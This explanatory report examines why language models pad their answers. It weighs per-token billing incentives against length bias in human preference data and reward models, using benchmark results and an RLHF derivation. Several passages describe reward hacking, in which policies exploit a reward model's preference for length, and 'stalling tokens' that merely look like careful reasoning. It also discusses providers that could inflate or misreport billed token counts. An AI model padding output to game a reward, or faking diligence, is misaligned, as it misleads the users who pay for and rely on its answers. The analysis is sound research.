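# Per-token billing, length bias in preference data, and pressure toward verbose models

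## What are the two pressures, and what counts as padding?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write more than the person asking needs. A question with a one-word answer can get a paragraph that opens with a compliment and ends with an offer of further help. There are two common explanations. The first is that labs, the companies that train models, tune them toward answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate longer answers higher. The second is that many providers, the companies that sell access to models, charge by the amount of text a model produces, so a wordier model can bring in more revenue from the same question.

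Both pressures could be real while only one of them makes answers longer. A company can have a motive to lengthen answers and never act on it, because training has already made them long. Telling the two apart requires knowing how providers count text, how training uses human judgements, and which parts of a long answer are padding.

### Tokens and what they cost

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, says in its price list, *Pricing*, that a token of English text is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed price per token is a natural way for a provider to cover its costs, because the energy a model uses to generate an answer grows roughly in line with the answer's length.

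Providers set one price for input tokens (the question and whatever material comes with it) and a higher one for output tokens. Claude Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. An answer of 400 output tokens, or about 300 words, therefore costs

400 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.01

A 100-token question adds a twentieth of a cent. If half of the answer is unnecessary, the customer wastes half a cent, too little to notice on a single question. A company that sends a million such questions a day would pay $5,000 a day for unnecessary text.

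Output costs five times as much as input at other price levels too, so a long answer adds far more to the bill than a question of the same length. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $8 and $40 for that model.

Tokens are an awkward unit of length, though, because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Antidisestablishmentarianism* is four tokens under one tokenizer and nine under another, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026). For ordinary English, *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports about 3.1 characters per token for the Claude 4.7 and 4.8 models and 4.2 to 4.8 for other model families. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned customers that the new tokenizer could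 split the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before.

A text of 1,600 characters is 400 tokens at four characters per token and about 516 tokens at 3.1. At $25 per million tokens, the price of the same text rises from 1 cent to about 1.3 cents. Readers should therefore use characters or words to compare how wordy two models are, and tokens to compare what they cost.

### Text received, tokens generated, tokens billed

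An answer's length can be measured in characters of text the user receives, tokens the model generates in producing it, or tokens billed, and these three counts can differ.

The widest gap today comes from reasoning tokens, which a model generates before its answer. Providers often hide this text but charge for it at the output price. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, leaving at most 162 for the visible answer. At $25 per million tokens, the customer would pay about 3 cents in total, and at most 0.4 cents of that would be for the visible answer. Google also quotes its output price as "including thinking tokens". According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude customers receive at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and pay for the full reasoning even if they choose to receive none of it.

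In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of how models express emotion in several languages, Grok-4-Fast used about 295 output tokens per item in Bangla but emitted only 2.6 emojis on average.

None of this shows waste. Reasoning helps on a proof or an obscure software bug, where a model that answers in one pass can't check its work. Many models also let customers set the reasoning effort, which gives them some control over the bill. OpenAI notes that higher effort doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens, and therefore the total cost.

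A provider could also overcharge by misreporting the token count. Artola Velasco and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus") and charge double. The user would see the same word either way. Their paper shows that per-token pricing gives providers an incentive to do this, but not that any provider has done it.

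| Case | Text received | Tokens generated | Tokens billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Damascus", honest count | 8 letters | 2 | 2 |
| "Damascus", false count | 8 letters | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI's sample record | at most 162 tokens' worth | 1,186 | 1,186 |

A larger bill can come from a longer visible answer, more hidden reasoning, a different tokenizer or a false report of the token count. Training on human preferences could explain the longer answer and perhaps some of the extra reasoning, but not a false report.

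### How human preferences shape a model

After its first round of training, a model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. To improve it, the lab collects preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Sometimes another model labels the pairs instead.

From these pairs the lab trains a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how such scores go wrong, describe the standard recipe, which uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the two answers have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

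P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the labels as closely as possible.

Then comes the training of the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A brake keeps the policy from drifting too far. Written out, the lab maximises

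average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how much each bit of drift costs. With a small β, the policy can go a long way in pursuit of reward. (Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the preference pairs directly. The raters' choices steer the result all the same.)

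Length bias can start in the preference labels. Raters find complicated answers hard to judge, as Wang and colleagues note, and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't include the reason a rater preferred an answer. If longer answers win more often in the data, a reward model can fit the data better by scoring length, whatever the raters' reasons were.

Length bias is the part of a preference or score that depends on length and not on quality. Suppose the length coefficient, which is the increase in reward for each extra token with quality held fixed, is 0.002. An answer with 200 needless tokens then gains 0.4 in reward, which raises its predicted chance of beating an equally good short answer from 50% to about 60%. During training, the policy gets that extra 0.4 each time it adds 200 needless tokens.

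Neither formula contains a price. A lab could in principle add a revenue term to the reward, but someone would have to decide to do it. Every other way money might lengthen answers also depends on a decision: what instructions to give raters, what value of β to use, whether to correct a known length bias, how much a model should reason by default, or which candidate model to release. If commercial pressure has any effect, it acts through decisions like these, so evidence for it would have to be found there.

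### What padding is

Padding is output that could go without making the answer less correct, complete or useful to the person who asked.

A sufficient answer to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Canberra." A padded answer might be: "Great question! The capital of Australia is Canberra. Many people assume that it is Sydney, the country's largest city. Let me know if you would like to learn more about Australia!" The short answer has 9 characters and the padded one has 180. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 2 tokens and 45 tokens.

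In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) built a test from prompts that need only a short reply. For each prompt they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. If reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer to a prompt, they rewrote or dropped the prompt. They measure how far a model's reply exceeds the minimal answer in characters, so that differences between tokenizers don't distort the comparison.

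What counts as padding depends on who asked and why, even in the Canberra example. The compliment and the closing offer are padding for nearly anyone. The sentence about Sydney is unnecessary for someone filling in a crossword, but it might help a pupil who thought the capital was Sydney. Outside simple factual questions, reasonable judges will sometimes disagree about what is padding, so any measurement of it is uncertain.

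Length alone is a much worse guide. A proof needs all its steps, and a tutorial for beginners has to explain what an expert would skip. Someone who asks whether a painkiller is safe alongside a blood-pressure drug may need the exceptions and warning signs more than the short answer. All of these can run to hundreds of words with no padding, while "Great question! Canberra." is mostly padding at 25 characters. Borisov and colleagues argue that without a baseline for what a prompt requires, a measure of length mixes necessary content with excess. It would also penalise a model for answering harder questions.

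Hidden reasoning needs a slightly different test, because deleting it afterward changes nothing the user sees, even though the answer may have depended on it. If the model would give an equally good answer in a second run with less reasoning, the extra reasoning in the first run was padding. Wang and colleagues describe a possible example, "stalling tokens", in which a model repeats its thoughts or makes pointless self-corrections that look like careful work. A customer who sees only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, is unlikely to notice.

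### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that training alone causes padding. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to pad because longer answers score higher. If this is right, a lab that sold only fixed-price subscriptions, or gave its models away, would get equally wordy models from the same data and methods.

A second possibility is that providers deliberately lengthen output to earn more. They might do this openly, with defaults that favour long answers or heavy reasoning, or covertly. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "token inflation" for adding hidden tokens to raise the bill without necessarily improving the answer. The term also covers simply overstating the count. *CoIn* (2025), a proposal for auditing such bills, points out that hidden reasoning often makes up most of the cost of a request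 and that users cannot verify it. This gives providers an opportunity to inflate bills, but it is weak evidence that they do so. The incentive also depends on pricing, because under a flat monthly fee each extra token costs the provider money and earns it nothing.

The third hypothesis, tolerance, is that training produces the padding and the lab knowingly leaves it alone because the bias does the lab little harm or even makes it money. The padding can persist without anyone setting out to lengthen responses, as long as other work keeps taking priority over a fix and nobody in the company has a strong reason to push for one.

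Tolerance is the hardest of the three to test. A lab that never noticed the length bias and a lab that noticed it but left it alone could produce models that write identical padded text. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the lab, once aware of the bias, measured it, had an easy correction available, and used that correction more readily where long answers cost it money than where they earned it money. The hypotheses can also be true together, in different proportions at different companies. A lab might correct length bias in its subscription chatbot but leave long default answers in the product it sells by the token.

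## How much of what models write is unnecessary?

Estimating how much of all model output is unnecessary would require a large sample of real conversations and a judgement of what the person needed in each one. It is much easier to ask models questions that need only a few words and count the extra words they write.

### Questions that need only a few words

Borisov and colleagues took this approach in YapBench, which they released in January 2026. They wrote minimal sufficient answers for its 304 English prompts. Sixty prompts give a model almost nothing to respond to, such as "42", a row of emojis or "it doesn't work", and the minimal answer is a short request for clarification or an "OK". Another 126 ask for a single fact, and the remaining 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

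The score for each reply, called the YapScore, is its surplus length in characters, ignoring formatting symbols:

YapScore = max(0, length of reply − length of minimal answer)

One prompt is a question about the capital of Australia. "Canberra" has 8 characters and the padded reply has 180, so the padded reply scores 180 − 8 = 172.

A companion measure, the YapTax, multiplies the surplus tokens by the model's output price. The padded reply has about 43 surplus tokens. At $25 per million tokens, that adds about $1.08 per thousand such replies.

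Borisov and colleagues rank models by a YapIndex, the average of the median scores from three groups of prompts. They tested 76 models, counting versions with reasoning switched on as separate models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, did best, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, did worst.

| Model | Vague prompts | Single facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
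| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 101 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 231 | 125 | 643.5 | 333 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

A surplus of 1,427 characters is roughly 270 words. Much of it is material a search engine might turn up. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash brought up Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum, Jackie Robinson's shirt and the spider that bites Spider-Man. The extra text can also introduce mistakes. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto is larger in diameter, even though the diameter it gave for Pluto was less than half of Mercury's.

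Per-token billing can't be the whole explanation for these differences. Anthropic sells both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 by the token, and Haiku's index is more than three times as high. The wordiest models also don't have the largest surplus charges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest YapTax, at $2.71 per thousand prompts, and GLM-4.5 was not in the top ten. GPT-4 was, at $1.39, even though it was the third most concise model, because its tokens cost so much.

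Newer models were slightly wordier. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in YapIndex.

Of the measures discussed here, YapScore comes closest to detecting padding, because it compares each reply with what the prompt required. It still overcounts a little, because 66 of the 172 surplus characters in the Canberra reply are the sentence about Sydney, which some readers would not consider padding. Borisov and colleagues reasoned that almost any model can answer these prompts and didn't check whether replies were correct, so a short wrong answer would score well.

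The larger problem is that the results may not generalize. Borisov and colleagues chose prompts for which brevity is ideal, so the scores don't measure how much of a legal memo or a tutorial is padding. They sent each prompt on its own, with no system prompt (the standing instructions a company usually adds to its chatbot), so answers in a consumer app may be longer or shorter. The ranking also predates the models released in 2026.

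### Longer answers to the same exam questions

Output has also grown on questions hard enough to need some working. In *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared the average number of tokens models used on three fixed sets of questions: GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test; the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems; and a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The models came out between June 2023 and April 2025.

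*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) quotes Epoch's estimates that response length grows each year by a factor of about 2.2 for models that answer directly and about 5 for models that reason first. The second estimate is based on only seven months of releases, because the earliest reasoning model in the data, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024.

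Harder questions can't explain this growth, because the questions stayed the same. Better answers explain much of it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 used 349 tokens per MATH question and got 23% right, while GPT-4.1, in April 2025, used 1,300 and got 83% right. Few people would give up that accuracy for shorter answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar trade-off in the cost of running benchmarks. A given level of performance has become cheaper, but higher scores require larger models and more reasoning, and the added cost has cancelled out the savings or sometimes exceeded them.

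But some models got longer without getting better. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so within six months:

| Questions | Tokens, May 2024 | Tokens, November 2024 | Accuracy, May 2024 | Accuracy, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 671 | 791 | 51% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond | 588 | 726 | 49% | 48% |
| Mock AIME | 736 | 991 | 6% | 6% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse on the mock AIME. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 23% between its May and September 2024 versions, while its output grew by only 2%. Its accuracy also rose on the other two sets, but its output grew by 23% and 28%. So length and accuracy can move separately, even though they rose together over the whole period.

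Epoch's data therefore measure length, and they show padding only where answers grew longer without becoming more accurate. Even the GPT-4o figures leave some doubt, because accuracy here depends only on the final answer, and a student might have found the November explanations easier to follow. Someone would have to read the two sets of answers side by side to find out.

### Reasoning tokens

YapScore excludes hidden reasoning. Switching reasoning on has no consistent effect on the excess length of the visible answer, though its effect on the bill is much more predictable. In YapBench, it left the index of Claude Opus 4.5 almost unchanged (97 to 99), halved that of DeepSeek V3.2 (426 to 215) and tripled that of Qwen-Plus (267 to 800).

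*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analysed 151 runs, with and without reasoning, on seven benchmarks. In the reasoning runs, reasoning tokens made up a median 94.7% of the inference cost (the total price of the input, reasoning and final answer). That share alone doesn't show how much of the reasoning was unnecessary. It is also raised by the choice of tasks, because several of the benchmarks need only a letter or a number as the final answer. The share would be lower for a request for a ten-page report.

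Wani and colleagues judge whether reasoning is worth the extra tokens by dividing the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the multiple of tokens the model used to get it. A gain of five points for five times the tokens gives a ratio of 1, which they treat as breaking even. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 had a ratio of 8.0 on AIME 2025, where each step of a solution depends on the one before. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests recall, its ratio was 1.3 at medium effort and 0.3 at the highest setting. Wani and colleagues suggest that longer thinking cannot reliably supply a fact the model never learned.

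More effort occasionally lowered accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 points lower on GPQA Diamond at maximum effort than at high effort, although on 198 questions that is only about three answers and could be chance. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that the break-even point is a convention. Someone checking a drug dose might be willing to pay fifty times as much for one more point of accuracy.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how many tokens they use. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since updated with 2026 models, counts all output tokens, including reasoning, on 200 questions in mathematics, coding and science. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort got 82.5% right and averaged 83,585 tokens per question, 26 times as many as GPT-5.4 at medium effort, which got 82.0% right with 3,177. DeepSeek's output charges for the whole test were still lower, at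 $4.70 against $9.50, because its tokens cost much less.

Token use also varies widely within a single model family. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens per question with 84.5% accuracy, and its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,481 with 83.0%. The drop in text was probably even larger, since the newer model's tokenizer tends to split the same text into more tokens.

Ordinary customers should expect smaller gaps than these. Du and colleagues dropped questions that nearly all or almost none of the models could solve, then kept those on which token counts varied most. This selection is a sensible way to find differences between models, but it means the factor of 26 doesn't represent typical use.

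It is also hard to infer padding from a comparison of two models, because a weaker model may need more tokens to reach the same answer. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,222 tokens and got 21.5% right, while the largest model in its family averaged 26,178 and got 67.5% right. The small model might do even worse with fewer tokens.

Holding the model fixed and changing only the effort setting gives a cleaner comparison. For GPT-5.5, the results of Du and colleagues work out as follows:

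| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Extra tokens per added point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 260 | – |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 27 |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 281 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 2,130 |
| Extra high | 90.0% | 13,271 | 2,169 |

The first 1,300 or so extra tokens are well worth generating, but beyond medium effort, each added point of accuracy takes more than 2,000 tokens per question. The model could already answer most of the questions at medium effort, so the additional reasoning on those was probably unnecessary. However, nobody knows in advance which questions will need it.

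Du and colleagues also tried to remove the excess by retraining a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. They penalised long output, most heavily on easy questions. On mathematics questions, the model's average output fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while accuracy went from 14.5% to 15.5%, so about 43% of this model's tokens were unnecessary. This is good evidence of padding, but the model got about 85% of the questions wrong both before and after retraining, and a stronger model may have less to cut.

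Researchers can also detect padding by asking questions that need no reasoning. Chiang and Lee (2024), whose work Borisov and colleagues summarise, used problems whose answers already appear in the prompt. Models with preference training still produced long calculations and often introduced errors in them.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on token counts for the leading commercial models. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (Nous Research, 2025) explains that labs hide the raw reasoning to stop competitors from training on it, so researchers use billed output tokens as a proxy for its length. They can see that a model used 10,000 tokens, but not whether half of them repeated the same check.

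### Do extra words make answers more accurate?

Leavitt and colleagues studied this question in small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They work at DatologyAI, which sells data curation (the selection and cleaning of training data), and their study tests the company's own product. The company therefore benefits commercially from a finding that curated data produces short, accurate answers.

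They trained models at three sizes, from about 1 billion to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each size, they trained one model on a public dataset and another on DatologyAI's curated version of it, using the same starting model and training method. At the largest size, the model trained on the curated data averaged 32.5 tokens per answer and 69.1% accuracy, compared with 59.6 tokens and 54.9% for the model trained on the original data.

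The difference in accuracy was not due to short answers being easier to mark as correct. When Leavitt and colleagues used a regression to compare answers of the same length on the same benchmark, the curated models were still 17.6 percentage points more likely to be right (95% confidence interval 13.3 to 21.8).

They then compared accuracy on eight kinds of task at the two larger sizes. The wordier uncurated model was never more accurate than the curated one, and Leavitt and colleagues conclude that generic wordiness does not improve accuracy. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the uncurated model also had worse training data and the experiment did not vary the length of a single model's answers. The uncurated model's biggest deficit, 54.9 points on locating objects in images, arose largely because it failed to give coordinates in a valid format. The results do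 show that the extra words were not enough to make up for worse data.

Reasoning did help on some tasks. At 2 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, which works through a problem step by step, beat the curated model by at least 2 points on four of the eight kinds of task, including by 17.1 points in mathematics. At 4 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 led by at least 2 points only on reading text and documents, by 2.9 points, and the curated model led on four kinds of task. Alibaba and DatologyAI trained their models differently and the comparison covers only two small sizes, so it is weak evidence that reasoning loses its value as models grow. A length-matched comparison was impossible for the larger Qwen model, because only 2.2% of its answers fell within the curated model's usual range of lengths.

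Image captions show that accuracy alone isn't enough to judge what counts as padding. At the smaller size, Qwen's captions scored 13.1 points higher than the curated model's at mentioning the objects in a picture, but 10.2 points lower on precision, the share of claims that reference captions supported. Someone taking inventory of a warehouse might prefer the longer caption, while someone who needs every statement to be right would be better off with the shorter one.

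### Writing more when unsure

Some extra length may come from uncertainty. A model that is unsure of the year of a treaty can name the century, describe the war and list the countries that signed, and still look partly right. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) call this verbosity compensation. In their experiments, as Borisov and colleagues report them, models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. GPT-4 did so about half the time on some tasks. The wordy answers were often less accurate and tended to have higher perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to the model.

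Uncertainty might itself cause models to pad their answers, independently of raters' preferences or revenue. But the evidence so far is a correlation, and hard questions could produce both the uncertainty and the length. Preference training might also contribute. If raters like answers that cover several possibilities, a model could learn to hedge at length when it is unsure.

Models may also write more than necessary when they are unsure what the user wants. On YapBench, GPT-5's median surplus was 8.5 characters when the prompt asked for a single fact and 272.5 when the prompt was too vague to answer. Borisov and colleagues attribute such replies to a general tendency to offer help rather than to missing knowledge, since a prompt like "42" asks no question. One could test where that tendency comes from by giving the same vague or difficult prompts to a model before and after preference training.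 If the extra length appeared only afterward, that would suggest that training causes the padding and that uncertainty at most determines when it occurs.

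## How does training come to reward longer answers?

Training can make answers longer in two ways, neither of which requires anyone to consider prices. When people or other models compare answers, the reward model can learn their bias toward longer ones and pass it on to the policy. When a program checks the answers instead, as it can in mathematics, that bias is absent, but the way the training algorithm averages over tokens can still favour length.

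### From raters to the reward model

Preferred answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, whether people or models do the judging, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025). They compared average lengths, in words, in four large collections of preference data:

| Collection | Judge | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS Arena | Chatbot users | 192 | 160 | 20% |
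| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, grading several qualities | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The gap is much smaller in UltraFeedback than in AlpacaEval, although GPT-4 judged both. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 graded each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness instead of just picking a winner, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reduced the influence of surface features. The prompts and answers also differ, so the grading method may not explain the whole difference. Still, a lab can probably change how much length affects its judges' decisions by changing what it asks them to assess.

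Raters' lean toward length is usually slight. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, worked with a public dataset from Anthropic in which the preferred answer is longer in 58% of pairs and shorter in 40%. But even a slight lean produces a length coefficient. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is 100 tokens longer, and raters pick the longer one 55% of the time. To fit those choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two rewards must differ by

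ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

which is 0.002 per token. A rater with this bias would choose the longer answer only 11 times out of 20 and might never notice.

The reward model can then rely on length more than the raters did, because length is much easier to detect than quality. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference data and found that the scores rose strongly with length. They call length a confounder because raters may prefer longer answers for other qualities that come with length, as well as for the length itself.

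One of their examples is a request to use the proverb "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote an 18-word sentence about a brother who never puts off repairs. Afterward it wrote 31 words in two sentences, instead of the one requested. The first was about fixing a car, and the second quoted the proverb.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how reward models come to depend on length by tracking the scores for each preference pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the two scores stayed close together, so the reward model had learned little from them. When it scored one answer much higher, that was usually the longer one, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the rater had preferred the shorter answer.

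The ordinary reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained had a similar weakness. It matched raters' choices on 80% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 59% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Some gap is expected even if length is a fair clue to quality, because relying on any clue leads to errors in the cases where it points the wrong way. But 59% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, so the model missed much of the information in raters' preferences for shorter answers.

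To see how the bias varies with length, Zhao and colleagues trained a small second model to predict the reward from length alone. Reward rose almost linearly with length for short answers and more slowly for medium ones, while for long answers the relation was weak and erratic. A single length coefficient is therefore an approximation that works best for short answers, where each extra token adds the most reward.

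### Can a few biased examples matter?

Biased labels can have an effect even when they are uncommon. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset of 71,600 pairs, removed every example that contained a list, and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on pairs of answers that were identical except that one used a list. The model scored the list version higher 51% of the time, which is close to neutral.

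They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one did not. When these made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the reward model preferred lists 77.5% of the time. At 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, it preferred them 71.5% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured bold text, also as 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

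These experiments tested formatting, not length. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in formatting, so the reward model had nothing else to learn from them. Real pairs in which the longer answer wins differ in many other ways, so it might take far more of those pairs to have the same effect. Still, the result makes an accidental length bias more plausible. It also means a lab that wanted longer answers could probably get them with a small, inconspicuous change to its data.

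### From the reward model to the policy

A slight bias in the reward can add a lot of length, and the training objective shows why. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability under the policy in training, and r(y) the reward. The lab maximises the average reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

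Now define a third distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Since Z does not depend on the policy, the objective is highest when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

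Suppose the reward rises by g for each token and otherwise doesn't depend on length. Each extra token then multiplies an answer's probability by exp(g/β), which is about 1.02 when g = 0.002 and β = 0.1. This compounds, so if one answer is 100 tokens longer than another, its probability relative to the shorter one rises by a factor of about 7.4.

To get the change in average length, suppose the starting model's answers to this prompt have roughly normally distributed lengths, with mean m and variance s². After training, the probability of length L is proportional to

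exp(−(L − m)² / (2s²)) × exp(gL / β)

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a new mean:

m + g × s² / β

So the average answer grows by g·s²/β. If s is 100 tokens, the growth is

0.002 × 100² / 0.1 = 200 tokens

A model that averaged 300 tokens on this prompt would now average 500, even though raters choose an answer with 100 extra tokens only 55% of the time.

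The extra 200 tokens raise the reward by 0.4. They also move the policy two standard deviations from where it started, which adds 2 to the KL divergence and 0.2 to the penalty. Beyond that point, another token would add more to the penalty than to the reward.

The added length depends heavily on the variance in the formula. If the starting model's answers to a factual question vary by only 10 tokens, the same bias adds just 2 tokens. The growth is largest for prompts that the model might answer in a line or in a page. This is consistent with YapBench, where GPT-5 wrote far more surplus text for vague prompts than for questions about single facts, although uncertainty about what the user wanted could produce the same pattern.

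The growth in length also depends on the KL penalty. Halving its coefficient β doubles the growth, and with no penalty the formula sets no limit. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training with no effective KL penalty, in which judge models scored answers to legal and financial questions. With every judge, average length rose from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900, just short of the 5,000-token cap. By the end, the cap was cutting off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. The experiment did not test separately whether the judges rewarded length, so the longer answers may partly reflect better coverage, although answers cut off mid-sentence are rarely useful to a lawyer.

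### An early experiment on three datasets

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues followed length through the whole process, from preference data to trained policy. They used Llama-7B, a small open model of the time, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of training. Their three datasets had very different sources of preference:

- WebGPT has human ratings of long answers to general questions.
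- Stack pairs up answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred.
- RLCD has no raters. A model wrote both answers, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the one to be rejected.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
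| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate after PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would have matched the raters' choices 56% of the time, and a reward model trained on nearly 20,000 examples matched them only 61.5% of the time. The reward model beat the length rule by a wider margin on Stack and RLCD, but its scores still correlated strongly with length.

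Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain came from length by grouping answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length ranges. If PPO had improved the answers in other ways, reward should have risen within each group. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 but the average gain within groups was only 0.02, so nearly all of it came from moving to longer answers. That estimate is unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a second run with a stronger drift penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, length accounted for 85% of the gain.

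They also replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content entirely:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models compared the trained policies with the starting model. Policies trained only to reach the target length beat it about as often as those trained on the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues took this as a sign that reward models of the time barely improved on a simple length target, and that a higher win rate can be a poor guide to what a model has learned. The simulated raters may also have had a length bias.

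The run with the stronger penalty provides a rough check on the formula for length growth. Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.04 to 0.12, so growth should have fallen to a third. It fell further on WebGPT, from 130 tokens to 20, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD, from 35 to 38. The answers on Stack were already close to the maximum length, which would have limited growth in both runs. The formula also assumes that reward rises linearly with length and that training continues until the policy reaches the best possible distribution, and neither is true in practice. It explains how a slight bias can have a large effect, but it predicts poorly how many tokens a given model will gain.

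### How much of the preference is legitimate?

Longer answers often contain more useful information. A longer reply on a programming site may have earned its upvotes by including a working example, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not biased. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative.

The derivation can take this into account. Suppose that each extra token also adds an average of b in real quality. The policy then grows by

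(g + b) × s² / β

If b = 0.001 and the other numbers stay the same, answers grow by 300 tokens, 200 from the bias and 100 from the link between length and quality. A reward model that fits the labels may learn the sum of g and b without separating them.

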